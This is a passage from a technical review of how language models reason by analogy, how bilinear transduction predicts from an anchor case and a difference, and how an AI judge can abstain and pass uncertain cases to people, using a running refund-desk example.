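In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in Hodel and West's alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
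|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

People in an earlier study averaged 51.5 percent on the problems with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 got nearly twice as many right, while GLM-5.3 scored well below people. Scores also varied widely by type of problem. When a sequence with letters two places apart contained one wrong letter, Qwen3.8-27B repaired it correctly only 3 percent of the time and Kimi-K3 48 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted such sequences correctly only 30 percent of the time.

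These results answer the objection that language models can apply such rules only in the familiar alphabet. GPT-5.4 almost never failed, and the paper mentions no code tool, so the model probably tracked the positions in its own reasoning. But the six kinds of rule are the ones Webb and colleagues used in 2022, and problems in this alphabet have been online since 2023. A model could do well here and still fail on a kind of rule it has never seen. Long and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability.

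Accuracy also reveals little about how a model reaches its answers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' internal components for an explanation. In early layers, some components turn words or letters into abstract variables based on how they relate to one another. Components in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and later ones turn the predicted variable back into a word or letter. Such a mechanism would not depend on a familiar alphabet, so it is less likely that the models only imitate text they have seen.

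### Stories with the same events but different causes

Stories are closer to legal cases than letter strings are, and researchers can write them so that surface and structure point in opposite directions. Much of this work uses 18 problems that Gentner and colleagues published in 1993. In one, a principal raises his own salary but says there is no money for the teachers, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office. The solver has to choose between two stories about a sailor:

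- The captain announces that he will take a vacation while everyone else stays on the ship. The sailor blows up his cabin in revenge.
- The sailor gets impatient for a vacation and tries to blow up the captain's cabin. Afterwards, the captain announces his own vacation and tells everyone else to stay and repair the ship.

Both stories have the same people and nearly the same events, but only in the first does the captain's unfairness cause the attack. Refund claims can differ in the same way. In N, the maker sent an update and the lock failed. In another claim, the lock might fail because the host ignored a dying battery, and the maker might then send an update to repair the lock. The two descriptions would share most of their words, but the host would be at fault only in the second.

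In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) first used BERT embeddings to compare an original story with a true and a false analogy. The original was closer to the true analogy in 78 percent of the problems, while people chose correctly 85 percent of the time. But the two similarity scores were usually close together, and the gap between them was unrelated to which problems people found easy. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed that the true analogy often follows the original sentence by sentence, while the false one does not. The embeddings may have reflected this resemblance in style instead of the causes in the stories.

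Models that can answer in words did better. GPT-4o chose correctly 82 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85 percent. When Inani and colleagues had each model write hints before answering, the scores rose to 89 and 92 percent. In their example, the hint already explains why one of the sailor stories fits better, so writing hints probably works as a first round of reasoning.

Earlier models were also sensitive to how problems were presented. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. The order made no difference to people. When the researchers rewrote the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original sentence by sentence, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent and people's fell from 78 to 70 percent. Eighteen stories are too few to be sure that the rewriting affected GPT-4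 more than people. A desk that asks a model to choose between precedents A and C can guard against the order effect by asking again with the order reversed and sending the claim to a person if the answer changes.

### What models represent but do not use

A model can detect an analogy and still give a wrong answer. Researchers can check for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the answers models gave when asked directly. One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, such as one about a business owner and one about a village presenter who both grow stronger through hardship. The other was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons.

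They measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above all the other candidates. The table shows the results for small Llama 3 models and for two much stronger models, which they could test only by prompting.

| Task | Llama 3, probed | Llama 3, asked | GPT-5.2, asked | Claude Opus 4.5, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

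The probe of Llama 3 identified parallel phrases far better than the model's answers did, but it may have picked up position more than meaning. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking candidates only by their distance in the text scored 0.98. The researchers shuffled the candidates when they asked the models directly, which removed this clue. On the stories, the probe did no better than the answers, so those results give no evidence either that the models encode more than their answers show. The stronger models did far better on the stories than the small ones.

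Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, give better evidence that a model can register a relation without applying it. They used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", and kept only those for which the model knew both authors. They then tried to repair the wrong answers in two steps:

1. They replaced the first pair with another pair that had the same relation and had led to a right answer elsewhere. This fixed between 32 and 38 percent of the errors, depending on the model.
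2. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's internal representation of the second item ("Jane Austen") into the position of the linking word "as". This fixed another 26 to 38 percent of those.

The first step suggests that the model sometimes fails to extract the relation, and the second suggests that it sometimes extracts the relation but doesn't carry it over to the new item. The figures for the second step are optimistic because the team reported the combination of layers that worked best. A refund desk can't edit a model's activations this way, but it can ask the model why the desk denied C and then, as a separate question, whether that reason holds in N. A mistake in the second answer would be easier to spot if the first answer was right.

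Lee and colleagues also measured how models align the parts of two stories. For each word or piece of a word in one story, they found the word or piece in the other story with the most similar internal representation. They counted a match only if each was the other's best match, then divided the number of matches by the length of the shorter story. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". This matching resembles the one-to-one rule in structure mapping, although nobody programmed that rule into the model.

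When Qwen2.5-14B chose the right story, the original story aligned better with that one than with a distractor that shared more of the original's nouns. When the model chose wrongly, the original aligned better with the distractor in most layers. A probe separated true analogies from distractors with an average accuracy of 83 percent in the middle layers. These results link alignment to success but do not show that better alignment would have changed the answers. All the models in this study are much older and smaller than today's best models.

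### Finding the useful case

Most of these tests give the model the original story and a few candidates. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) point out that this removes the need for retrieval, which is often the hard part. Without supplied candidates, a person or model may have to search everything they know, and the most useful item may share no words with the new problem.

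There is less evidence on retrieval, but it suggests that a model that scores well with a few candidates may still do poorly when searching a whole case base. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* describes a test built from 340 pairs of analogous stories. Models did considerably worse when they had to find the matching story in the full bank than when they chose from a few options. McGovern and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a harder task than most by having them rank 20 candidates, but a desk with thousands of past claims would still need another way to select those 20.

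How a system describes each case also affects which cases it can find. In an example from Petersen and colleagues, someone who remembers the solar system as held together by gravity may not think of an atom, which is held together by a different force. Someone who remembers it more generally, as objects circling a central force, is more likely to make the connection. Similarly, if the refund desk files C under "power cut", a model may never connect it with a smart lock. The desk could have a model write several descriptions of N at different levels of generality and search with each. This would widen the shortlist but also add more poor matches for the model to reject.

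### Judging whether a difference matters

Once a model has a precedent, it has to decide which differences from the new case are important. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this with artificial trade-secret disputes based on the factors and hierarchy in CATO. In each problem, the new case and the precedent had four factors each. There were three tasks:

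1. List the distinctions. These are factors that helped the winner of the precedent but are missing from the new case, and factors that favour the losing side but appear only in the new case.
2. Given one distinction, say whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the other side could downplay it. A lawyer can emphasise it if nothing in the other case supports the same broader point. The other side can downplay it if something does.
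3. List every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side cannot downplay.

N differs from A because it lacks p2 (a defect in the host's control) and has d2 (a cause outside the host's control). If the desk's hierarchy groups the choice of a smart lock with p2, the guest can downplay the missing p2. The guest cannot downplay d2, because nothing in A favours the host, so d2 is then the only significant distinction.

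A rule-based program computed the correct answers, and a model's answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. Every model got all 253 problems right in the first task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the other two tasks. The last column is a rough estimate of the score a model would get on the third task if each problem had four distinctions and the model judged each one as accurately as in the second task.

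| Model | Second task | Third task | Third task, if four separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09 | 23.32 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77 | 21.74 | 54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66 | 33.99 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08 | 22.53 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82 | 11.46 | 18 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04 | 0.00 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe performance on the third task as a collapse. For the two Qwen3 models, most of the drop could come from needing several correct judgments in a row. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than this would predict. Either they had trouble keeping track of the whole problem, or the distinctions in the third task were harder. In one example, gpt-oss-120b called the similarity of two products a significant distinction because it had overlooked another factor in the precedent that supported the same legal issue.

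The test covers only part of what a judge does. The researchers gave each model the factors and the hierarchy, so the models did not have to decide which facts matter or which can substitute for one another. A high score would show that a model can apply that theory consistently, but not that it could have worked out, without a hierarchy, that being locked out in the street matters more than losing power indoors.

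No one seems to have published a rerun of this test with the models of 2026. Those models would probably do better, given how much letter-string scores have risen. A desk that already has a hierarchy can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program apply the hierarchy, as Zhang and colleagues did to produce their answer key.

### What longer reasoning adds

In the legal test, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3's accuracy from 30 to 79 percent on the second task and from 0 to 34 percent on the third. But models often reasoned longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones.

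Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive reasoning. A simpler explanation is that hard problems take longer and produce more errors. If so, cutting the reasoning short would not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the pattern, using slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks. A desk could send claims with unusually long reasoning to a supervisor, but only after checking that length predicts errors in its own model.

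More reasoning effort seems to help most when the problem has definite rules. In the letter-string comparison, GPT-5.4 solved 89 percent of the problems with neighbouring letters at low effort and 99 percent at high effort. In *LegalScope* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 points higher at high effort than at medium effort on legal exams, but only 1.8 points higher on the analysis of real cases. *LegalScope* cautions that its comparisons of model variants do not isolate the effect of reasoning effort. Still, a setting that improves exam scores may not improve a desk's verdicts equally.

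### Differences that should not matter

A judge also has to ignore legally irrelevant differences. *Judge AI* (2026) gave language models appeals in which precedent supported either upholding or overturning the lower court's decision, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. When precedent supported upholding the decision, the newer models almost always upheld it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Sympathy affected their decisions mainly when precedent supported overturning the lower court.

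The paper suggests that the models lean towards upholding decisions because courts do so in the great majority of real appeals. Following a precedent that agrees with this tendency is easy, so success there is weak evidence that the model can set irrelevant facts aside. The refund desk should test its model on claims where the precedent goes against the model's usual verdict. If the model tends to deny claims like N, the desk could add the precedent D, a refund granted because a burst water main blocked the entrance, and describe the guest as polite in one version and rude in another. The model should grant the refund both times.

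## Predicting outside the data from differences between cases

A past case can also be the starting point for a calculation. Suppose the refund desk pays guests for each night without heating, and its longest claim so far covered five nights. A claim for eight nights calls for a larger payment than any on file, so copying the nearest decision would underpay the guest. The desk could instead start from the five-night payment and add payment for three more nights.

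Netanyahu and colleagues developed this idea into a general method called bilinear transduction. It predicts the answer for a new case from a known case, the anchor, and the difference between the two. The method can then treat an out-of-support case as a new combination of an anchor and a difference that each appeared in training.

### An anchor and a difference

The prediction for a new case x with anchor x′ is

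h(x) = ⟨f(x − x′), g(x′)⟩

where f and g are neural networks that each return a list of p numbers, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two lists. The network f receives only the difference, and g receives only the anchor.

Suppose a model has to learn 2ˣ from inputs between 0 and 4. Since 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ = 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ, lists of one number are enough, with f returning 2 to the power of the difference and g returning 2 to the power of the anchor. For x = 6, the model can take 4 as the anchor, which leaves a difference of 2. The prediction is 4 × 16 = 64, which is correct. The training data contain the anchor 4 and differences of 2, such as the one between 1 and 3, but never both together, because that would require an example at 6.

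A small table shows why the training data determine the answer. Each entry is the value of 2ˣ at the anchor plus the difference.

| Anchor | Difference 0 | Difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | ? |

If every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, a difference of 2 must multiply both rows by the same factor. That factor is 4 in the first row, so the missing entry is 64. An ordinary network that maps x directly to 2ˣ doesn't have this constraint, so its prediction at x = 6 can be almost anything.

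The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Pair every training case xᵢ with every other training case xⱼ.
2. Train f and g until ⟨f(xᵢ − xⱼ), g(xⱼ)⟩ is close to the known answer for xᵢ.
3. For a new case, list the training cases whose difference from it lies within a small distance ρ of some difference seen in training.
4. Pick one of these at random as the anchor and apply the formula.

When ρ is zero, any anchor from 2 to 4 can be used for x = 6, and perfect networks give 64 from each. A builder can compute the answer from several anchors and compare the results. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, although agreement does not prove them right.

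No anchor is usable for x = 9, because the largest difference in training is 4 and even the nearest anchor leaves a difference of 5. Training doesn't determine what f returns for a difference of 5, so the method has no guarantee beyond x = 8.

### What the theorem guarantees

Netanyahu and colleagues prove a limit on the error under three assumptions:

- Coverage: anchors and differences can each be split into two groups so that the training data cover three of the four pairings. New cases may come from the fourth. A number κ limits how thinly the training data may cover the pairings they need to cover.
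- Structure: the true answer is a dot product of p numbers that depend on the difference and p numbers that depend on the anchor, whichever permitted anchor the method picks. Its size never exceeds M.
- Variety: in the pairing of the two first groups, the true lists vary in all p directions. The number σ² is a lower limit on this variation.

In the table, anchor 2 and difference 0 are the first groups. If both entries in the first row were 0, working out the missing entry would mean dividing by zero, and any number would fit. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) explains that, in general, the top-left block must contain every independent pattern in the whole table.

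The theorem concerns squared error, averaged over all the pairs that the training source could produce. If the training error is at most σ²/4κ, then

test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

A perfect fit in training therefore means perfect predictions for the new combinations. For an imperfect fit, the bound is very loose. Netanyahu and colleagues note that κ is at least 1 and M is at least σ, so the factor is never below 65. If M is ten times σ, the factor exceeds 640,000.

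Patterns in real data usually have many directions, each a little less important than the last, rather than exactly p. Simchowitz and colleagues extended the theory to such patterns and gave a two-stage training procedure. Its error on the missing pairings still shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided that similar coverage conditions hold.

### Tests on curves and robots

Netanyahu and colleagues first tried bilinear transduction on curves, training on inputs from 20 to 40 and testing on 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. It accurately continued a sawtooth and a wave with two alternating periods, while ordinary networks failed. It also continued a repeating pattern that grew in height. Its predictions stayed accurate up to a distance beyond the training data about equal to the width of that data, as in the example of 2ˣ, where inputs from 0 to 4 allow predictions up to 8.

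The method did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8, trained on inputs from −1 to 1 and tested up to 1.6 on either side. The team explains that periodic functions have symmetries that keep p small. For instance, sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b is a sum of two products. But polynomials also satisfy the structure assumption if p is large enough. The square (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² needs three products, and a polynomial of degree 8 needs nine. The method probably did worse because the training data lacked variety. Between −1 and 1, powers such as x⁶ and x⁸ are so similar that the data barely distinguish the nine directions, which makes σ tiny and the bound useless.

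The team then tested the method on simulated robots and on predicting where to grasp an object. In the pushing task, for example, all the training goals lay on one side of the table and all the test goals on the other. The table below shows average errors outside the training range. The network in the fourth column also received an anchor and a difference, but it could combine them in any way.

| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network given pairs | Bilinear transduction |
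|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball of a new mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

On pushing, bilinear transduction's error was about a thirteenth of the ordinary network's. Using pairs without the product form brought only part of this gain, so the product form also contributed. Reaching was easy enough that a linear model did equally well. The ranking also depended on details of the set-up. When the team added a preprocessing step that helps networks learn repeating patterns, the ordinary network did better than bilinear transduction at striking the ball, with an error of 0.151 against 0.256.

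The grasping result needed outside knowledge of object categories, which the team used during training to pair mugs only with mugs, bottles with bottles and teapots with teapots. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.027 with this restriction and 0.068 when any object could be an anchor for any other. A version that learned from object labels which pairs to use had an error of 0.024 and didn't need the labels at test time. A refund desk might similarly have to compare lockouts only with lockouts, because the difference between a lockout and a heating failure may follow no simple pattern.

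### Materials with record values

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, used the method to look for exceptional materials and molecules. They removed the 5 percent with the highest values of a property, such as stiffness, and trained a model on most of the rest. To predict the stiffness of a compound of nitrogen and osmium, for example, the model started from a compound of nitrogen and iridium. In the matching pair from training, ruthenium replaced rhodium. Both replacements move one place left in the periodic table.

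Bilinear transduction had the lowest average error on 10 of 12 properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules, but some of its leads were too small to mean much. For refractive index, its error was 3.81 and that of CrabNet, a specialised network, was 3.92, each with a standard error of about 0.5. On solids with ordinary values, CrabNet was more accurate for all 12 properties. A builder who adopts the method for unfamiliar cases may therefore want to keep another model for familiar ones.

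The model still missed many exceptional materials. In one database, it recognised half of the solids whose resistance to compression was above the training range, compared with 31 percent for CrabNet. In a small set of steels, it recognised none of the exceptionally strong ones.

Segal and colleagues caution that the theorem may not fully apply here, because it covers inputs outside the training range and in their test the outputs were outside the training range. For the same reason, the theorem may not cover a court case in which fairly ordinary facts justify a record award.

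### Choosing better anchors

Much of the later work has focused on choosing anchors. Song, Lee and Kim (2024) applied bilinear transduction to systems that learn to act from a fixed record of past behaviour in *Compositional Conservatism*. They trained a separate component to take a few simulated steps from an unfamiliar situation back towards familiar ones, and used the end point as the anchor. This makes the anchor likely to be familiar and keeps the difference small. Adding this component to four existing algorithms generally improved them.

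*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots that act from camera images. The system learns which anchors lead to good predictions on held-out examples. It also generates a range of possible actions, because a robot can often do a task in more than one way and the average of two good movements may be a bad one. Averaging verdicts can cause the same problem. For example, if a desk may either rebook a guest or refund the stay, doing half of each may not help anyone.

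Across simulated tasks with unseen goals, the new system succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary bilinear transduction and 30 percent for a standard policy. On two tasks with real robots, the rates were 50, 39 and 18 percent, respectively. Learned anchors contributed to the gain. In a separate comparison, the system succeeded 81 percent of the time with learned anchors and 66 percent with random anchors.

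Jung and colleagues also tested a warning signal that requires no trial on the new goals. They measured how well the training data covered the difference between each new situation and its anchor. Errors tended to be larger where coverage was poor. An AI judge could run the same check before it predicts. This would add to a distance-based detector, because a case can be far from every past case and still differ from its anchor in a familiar way.

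The anchor can also be a whole task. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, trained language models to solve a new task from a known task and a described change. In one test, the models had to work out unseen combinations of text operations, such as mirroring a word and then removing its vowels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Correct |
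|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a few examples | 19.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a vote over 16 answers | 30.2 |
| Known operations chosen by search | 45.3 |
| Known operations supplied correctly | 76.0 |

The last two rows differ only in who chose the operations, so poor choices lowered the score by about 31 points. In another test, models trained on sets of two to five digits had to predict whether a hidden set of six contained an odd number of ones. Guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy. The models' accuracy rose from 53 to 66 percent, and reached 100 percent when the researchers supplied the right anchor.

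This approach could suit an AI judge because words can express differences that numbers cannot. A model could receive a past case and the change "the maker caused the failure, not the host". But Ousherovitch and Wang had to tell their models during training how the tasks were related. A desk would need pairs of past claims labelled with the relevant change, and staff may disagree about what that change is.

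### Learning from pairs of past cases

Case-based reasoning has a similar method, the case difference heuristic. It compares pairs of past cases and attributes the difference between their solutions to the difference between their problems. The system can then learn adaptation rules from the cases instead of needing them written by hand. An early system, described in *Adaptation Knowledge Discovery from a Case Base*, learned such rules to support decisions on breast cancer treatment.

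In *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested a neural version that estimated a person's age from a photograph. The system found a similar photograph, predicted the age difference between the two people and added it to the known age. In the tests on unfamiliar ages, the training photographs showed only people aged 20 to 50. The table gives average errors in years.

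| People tested | Ordinary network | Nearest case, unchanged | Nearest case plus predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| 50 to 70 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| Over 70 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 28.8 |

Predicted differences helped in all three groups, but an error of 29 years is too large to be useful. When the training data covered all ages, the ordinary network did better, with an error of 6.0 years against 7.9 for the system that predicted differences. That system learned from random pairs, so few of its training examples involved the small corrections that a close match needs.

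### Whether verdicts fit the method

No one seems to have published a test of bilinear transduction on verdicts. The nearest work, *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), describes a system for Chinese criminal cases. The system starts from the statutory base sentence, adjusts it for how the facts differ from those of retrieved precedents, and takes account of mitigating factors. However, the designers chose this formula instead of learning it from pairs of cases, and they did not test it on sentences outside the recorded range. With GPT-4o as its language model, the system predicted the right charges in 88 percent of cases but the right range of prison terms in only 41 percent.

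To use bilinear transduction, a judge must be able to subtract one case from another in a meaningful way. The refund desk can do this by subtracting its lists of factors. Case N, the guest locked out by a software update, differs from C only by adding p1 (the guest could not enter). It differs from A by losing p2 (a defect in the host's control) and gaining d2 (a cause outside the host's control). But no two of the three past cases differ from each other in the way that N differs from A, B or C, so the method has no usable anchor for N. The desk would first need a pair of decided claims that differ, for example, only in whether the guest could enter.

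Subtraction also leaves out why a difference matters. A judge who distinguishes a precedent has to explain why its differences from the new case matter, whereas f can only learn the usual effect of such differences from other pairs of cases.

That effect must also follow a similar pattern from one anchor to the next, as it does with compound interest on an unpaid court award. Suppose an award of $10,000 grows by 5 percent a year, and the past cases involve delays of up to four years. Two more years add more dollars to a larger debt, but they always multiply it by 1.1025. For a delay of six years, the model can therefore multiply the four-year debt of $12,155 by 1.1025 to get the correct amount, $13,401.

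Predicting from differences can fail when there is a filing deadline. Suppose claimants must sue within six years, and every past claim was filed within four years and so was in time. A new claim arrives after seven years. The model takes a four-year claim as its anchor and adds a difference of three years. In training, three more years never changed the verdict, so the model wrongly accepts the claim. The anchor and the difference are both familiar, the training error is zero, and every permitted anchor gives the same wrong answer. The structure assumption is false here, but no one could tell that from the past cases.

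Past cases on both sides of the deadline would help only partly, because each anchor has its own cut-off. With a three-year deadline, a claim filed after one year could be filed up to two years later and still be on time, but a claim filed after two years could be filed only one year later. To represent these cut-offs exactly, the formula needs at least four products if the desk counts whole years and more than a thousand if it counts days.

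Bilinear transduction is therefore better suited to predicting amounts that change smoothly, such as interest or payment per night, than to predicting yes-or-no verdicts. Where a written rule sets a deadline or a maximum payment, an ordinary program can apply it after the model predicts the amount. But the program cannot apply a threshold that nobody has written down, such as the point at which a long series of small faults entitles a guest to cancel the whole stay.

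## Withholding a verdict and passing cases to people

When an AI judge cannot decide a case reliably, it can abstain, passing the case to a person or a stronger system without giving a verdict. In selective judging, each verdict comes with a confidence score, and the system accepts the verdict only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among accepted verdicts, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict.

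Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured this trade-off with Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 test items, and 94.7 percent of those verdicts were right. On the other 1,106 items, only 67.7 percent were right. Accepting only the first group would cover 77 percent of the items and cut the error rate from about 11.5 to 5.3 percent.

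The score must rank right verdicts above wrong ones, and asking a model how confident it is may not produce such a score. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four language models choose the better of two answers. They compared scores by AUROC, which here is the probability that a right verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 for stated confidence, no better than guessing, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the probability the model assigned to its choice.

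Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results improved this score. If a model prefers answer A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the average is 0.6, which correctly indicates low confidence.

### How calibration gives a guarantee

A judge may be right on fewer than 90 percent of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.9. On one of the benchmarks in *SCOPE*, models were wrong on 18 to 25 percent of the verdicts they gave a probability above 0.9. To find out how often verdicts above a threshold are right, a builder needs a calibration set, meaning cases with known right verdicts that were not used to train the judge.

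Suppose the judge accepts 59 calibration cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of 59 right verdicts would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The builder can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate among accepted verdicts is below 5 percent. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to any number of errors. To make the same claim, the builder needs 93 accepted cases if there is one error and 124 if there are two.

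This works for one threshold chosen in advance. If a builder tries 100 thresholds, there are 100 chances for one to produce a clean record by luck. The builder can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of a false assurance by 100, which raises the requirement from 59 flawless verdicts to 149. Alternatively, the builder can start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails.

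### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A refund desk could build these sets as follows:

1. Take 99 calibration claims.
2. Score how badly the judge's output fits each right verdict, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave that verdict.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
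4. For a new claim, return every verdict whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set includes every verdict to which the judge gives a probability of at least 30 percent. If the judge gives a claim 95 percent for a refund and 5 percent for denial, the set contains only the refund. If case N, the guest locked out by a software update, gets 55 and 45 percent, its set contains both verdicts and the desk sends the case to a supervisor.

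The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from a single source satisfy this. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the cutoff at least 90 percent of the time. Researchers also call this probability "coverage", but it is different from a judge's coverage.

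The 90 percent applies to all sets together, not to single-verdict sets alone. Suppose half of the claims get a set with both verdicts. Such a set always contains the correct verdict, so all the errors fall in the other half, where up to 20 percent of verdicts may be wrong.

How well a set's width indicates a hard case depends on the criterion being judged. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested this with four models that scored summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 5. The sets contained the human score at least as often as guaranteed. The correlation between a set's width and the model's error was 0.58 across all models and criteria, but within single criteria it was only 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance.

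The width of a set is a poor guide to how difficult an individual summary is to score, because their formula includes every score within a fixed distance of the model's own. With a distance of 1, a score of 3 gives {2, 3, 4} and a score of 5 gives {4, 5}. For a given model and criterion, width depends only on how close the score is to the end of the scale. Many sets were also too wide to be useful, averaging between 4.5 and 5 of the five possible scores for fluency and consistency. A desk that wants width to reflect difficulty should build its sets from probabilities, which vary from claim to claim.

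### Three ways to bound the error rate

*SCOPE* sets its threshold with a running total. For a target error rate α, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set subtracts α and each wrong one adds 1 − α. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. With a target of 5 percent, 20 correct verdicts and no errors are enough, compared with 59 under the Clopper–Pearson bound. The guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so any one set may produce a threshold that lets through more errors.

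Badshah and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with 1,000 random splits of the data. With a target error rate of 10 percent, the average error was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. Coverage ranged from 25 percent for the weakest judge on the hardest benchmark to 98 percent for a stronger judge on an easier one.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same researchers, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, added a second attempt before abstention. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads the top three results and tries again with a second threshold. If its confidence is still too low, it abstains. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives 95 percent confidence for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In the main experiments, the researchers searched through many pairs, and a stricter variant corrects for this.

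Average error stayed at or below the target in every configuration. On one set of questions, with a 20 percent error target, the search raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7 to 82 percent. However, the search results made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases. For N, a search could find how a maker can disable a lock remotely, but not whether this desk makes hosts pay for that.

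The table shows the percentage of cases that judges decided at different error targets.

| Method, judge and benchmark | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 2 | 25 | 56 | 80 | 99 |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 7 | 54 | 79 | 95 | 100 |
| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 21 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain, Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 2 | 26 | 64 | 86 | 100 |

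These judges are small by current standards, and stronger ones would probably decide more cases at the same target. But a strict target can leave almost all cases to people if the judge makes many errors that its confidence does not reveal.

A third method is for choices among many options. When a judge spreads its probability over ten candidates, the top probability becomes a poor guide to whether its choice is right. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the decision in two. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the candidate people prefer. The judge then picks its first choice from the shortlist if that choice leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains. With a 10 percent error limit on the second step, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9,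 so at least 81 percent of accepted choices should be right.

This combined guarantee needs the extra assumption that the shortlist does not miss the right candidate more often when the judge is more confident, which the data supported. With ten candidates and a required confidence of 90 percent, the best version met the 81 percent target in 94 to 97 percent of random splits, while a comparable one-step method met it in 58 to 79 percent. Coverage was 40 to 49 percent for the smallest judge and 64 to 72 percent for the largest.

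### When the mix of cases changes

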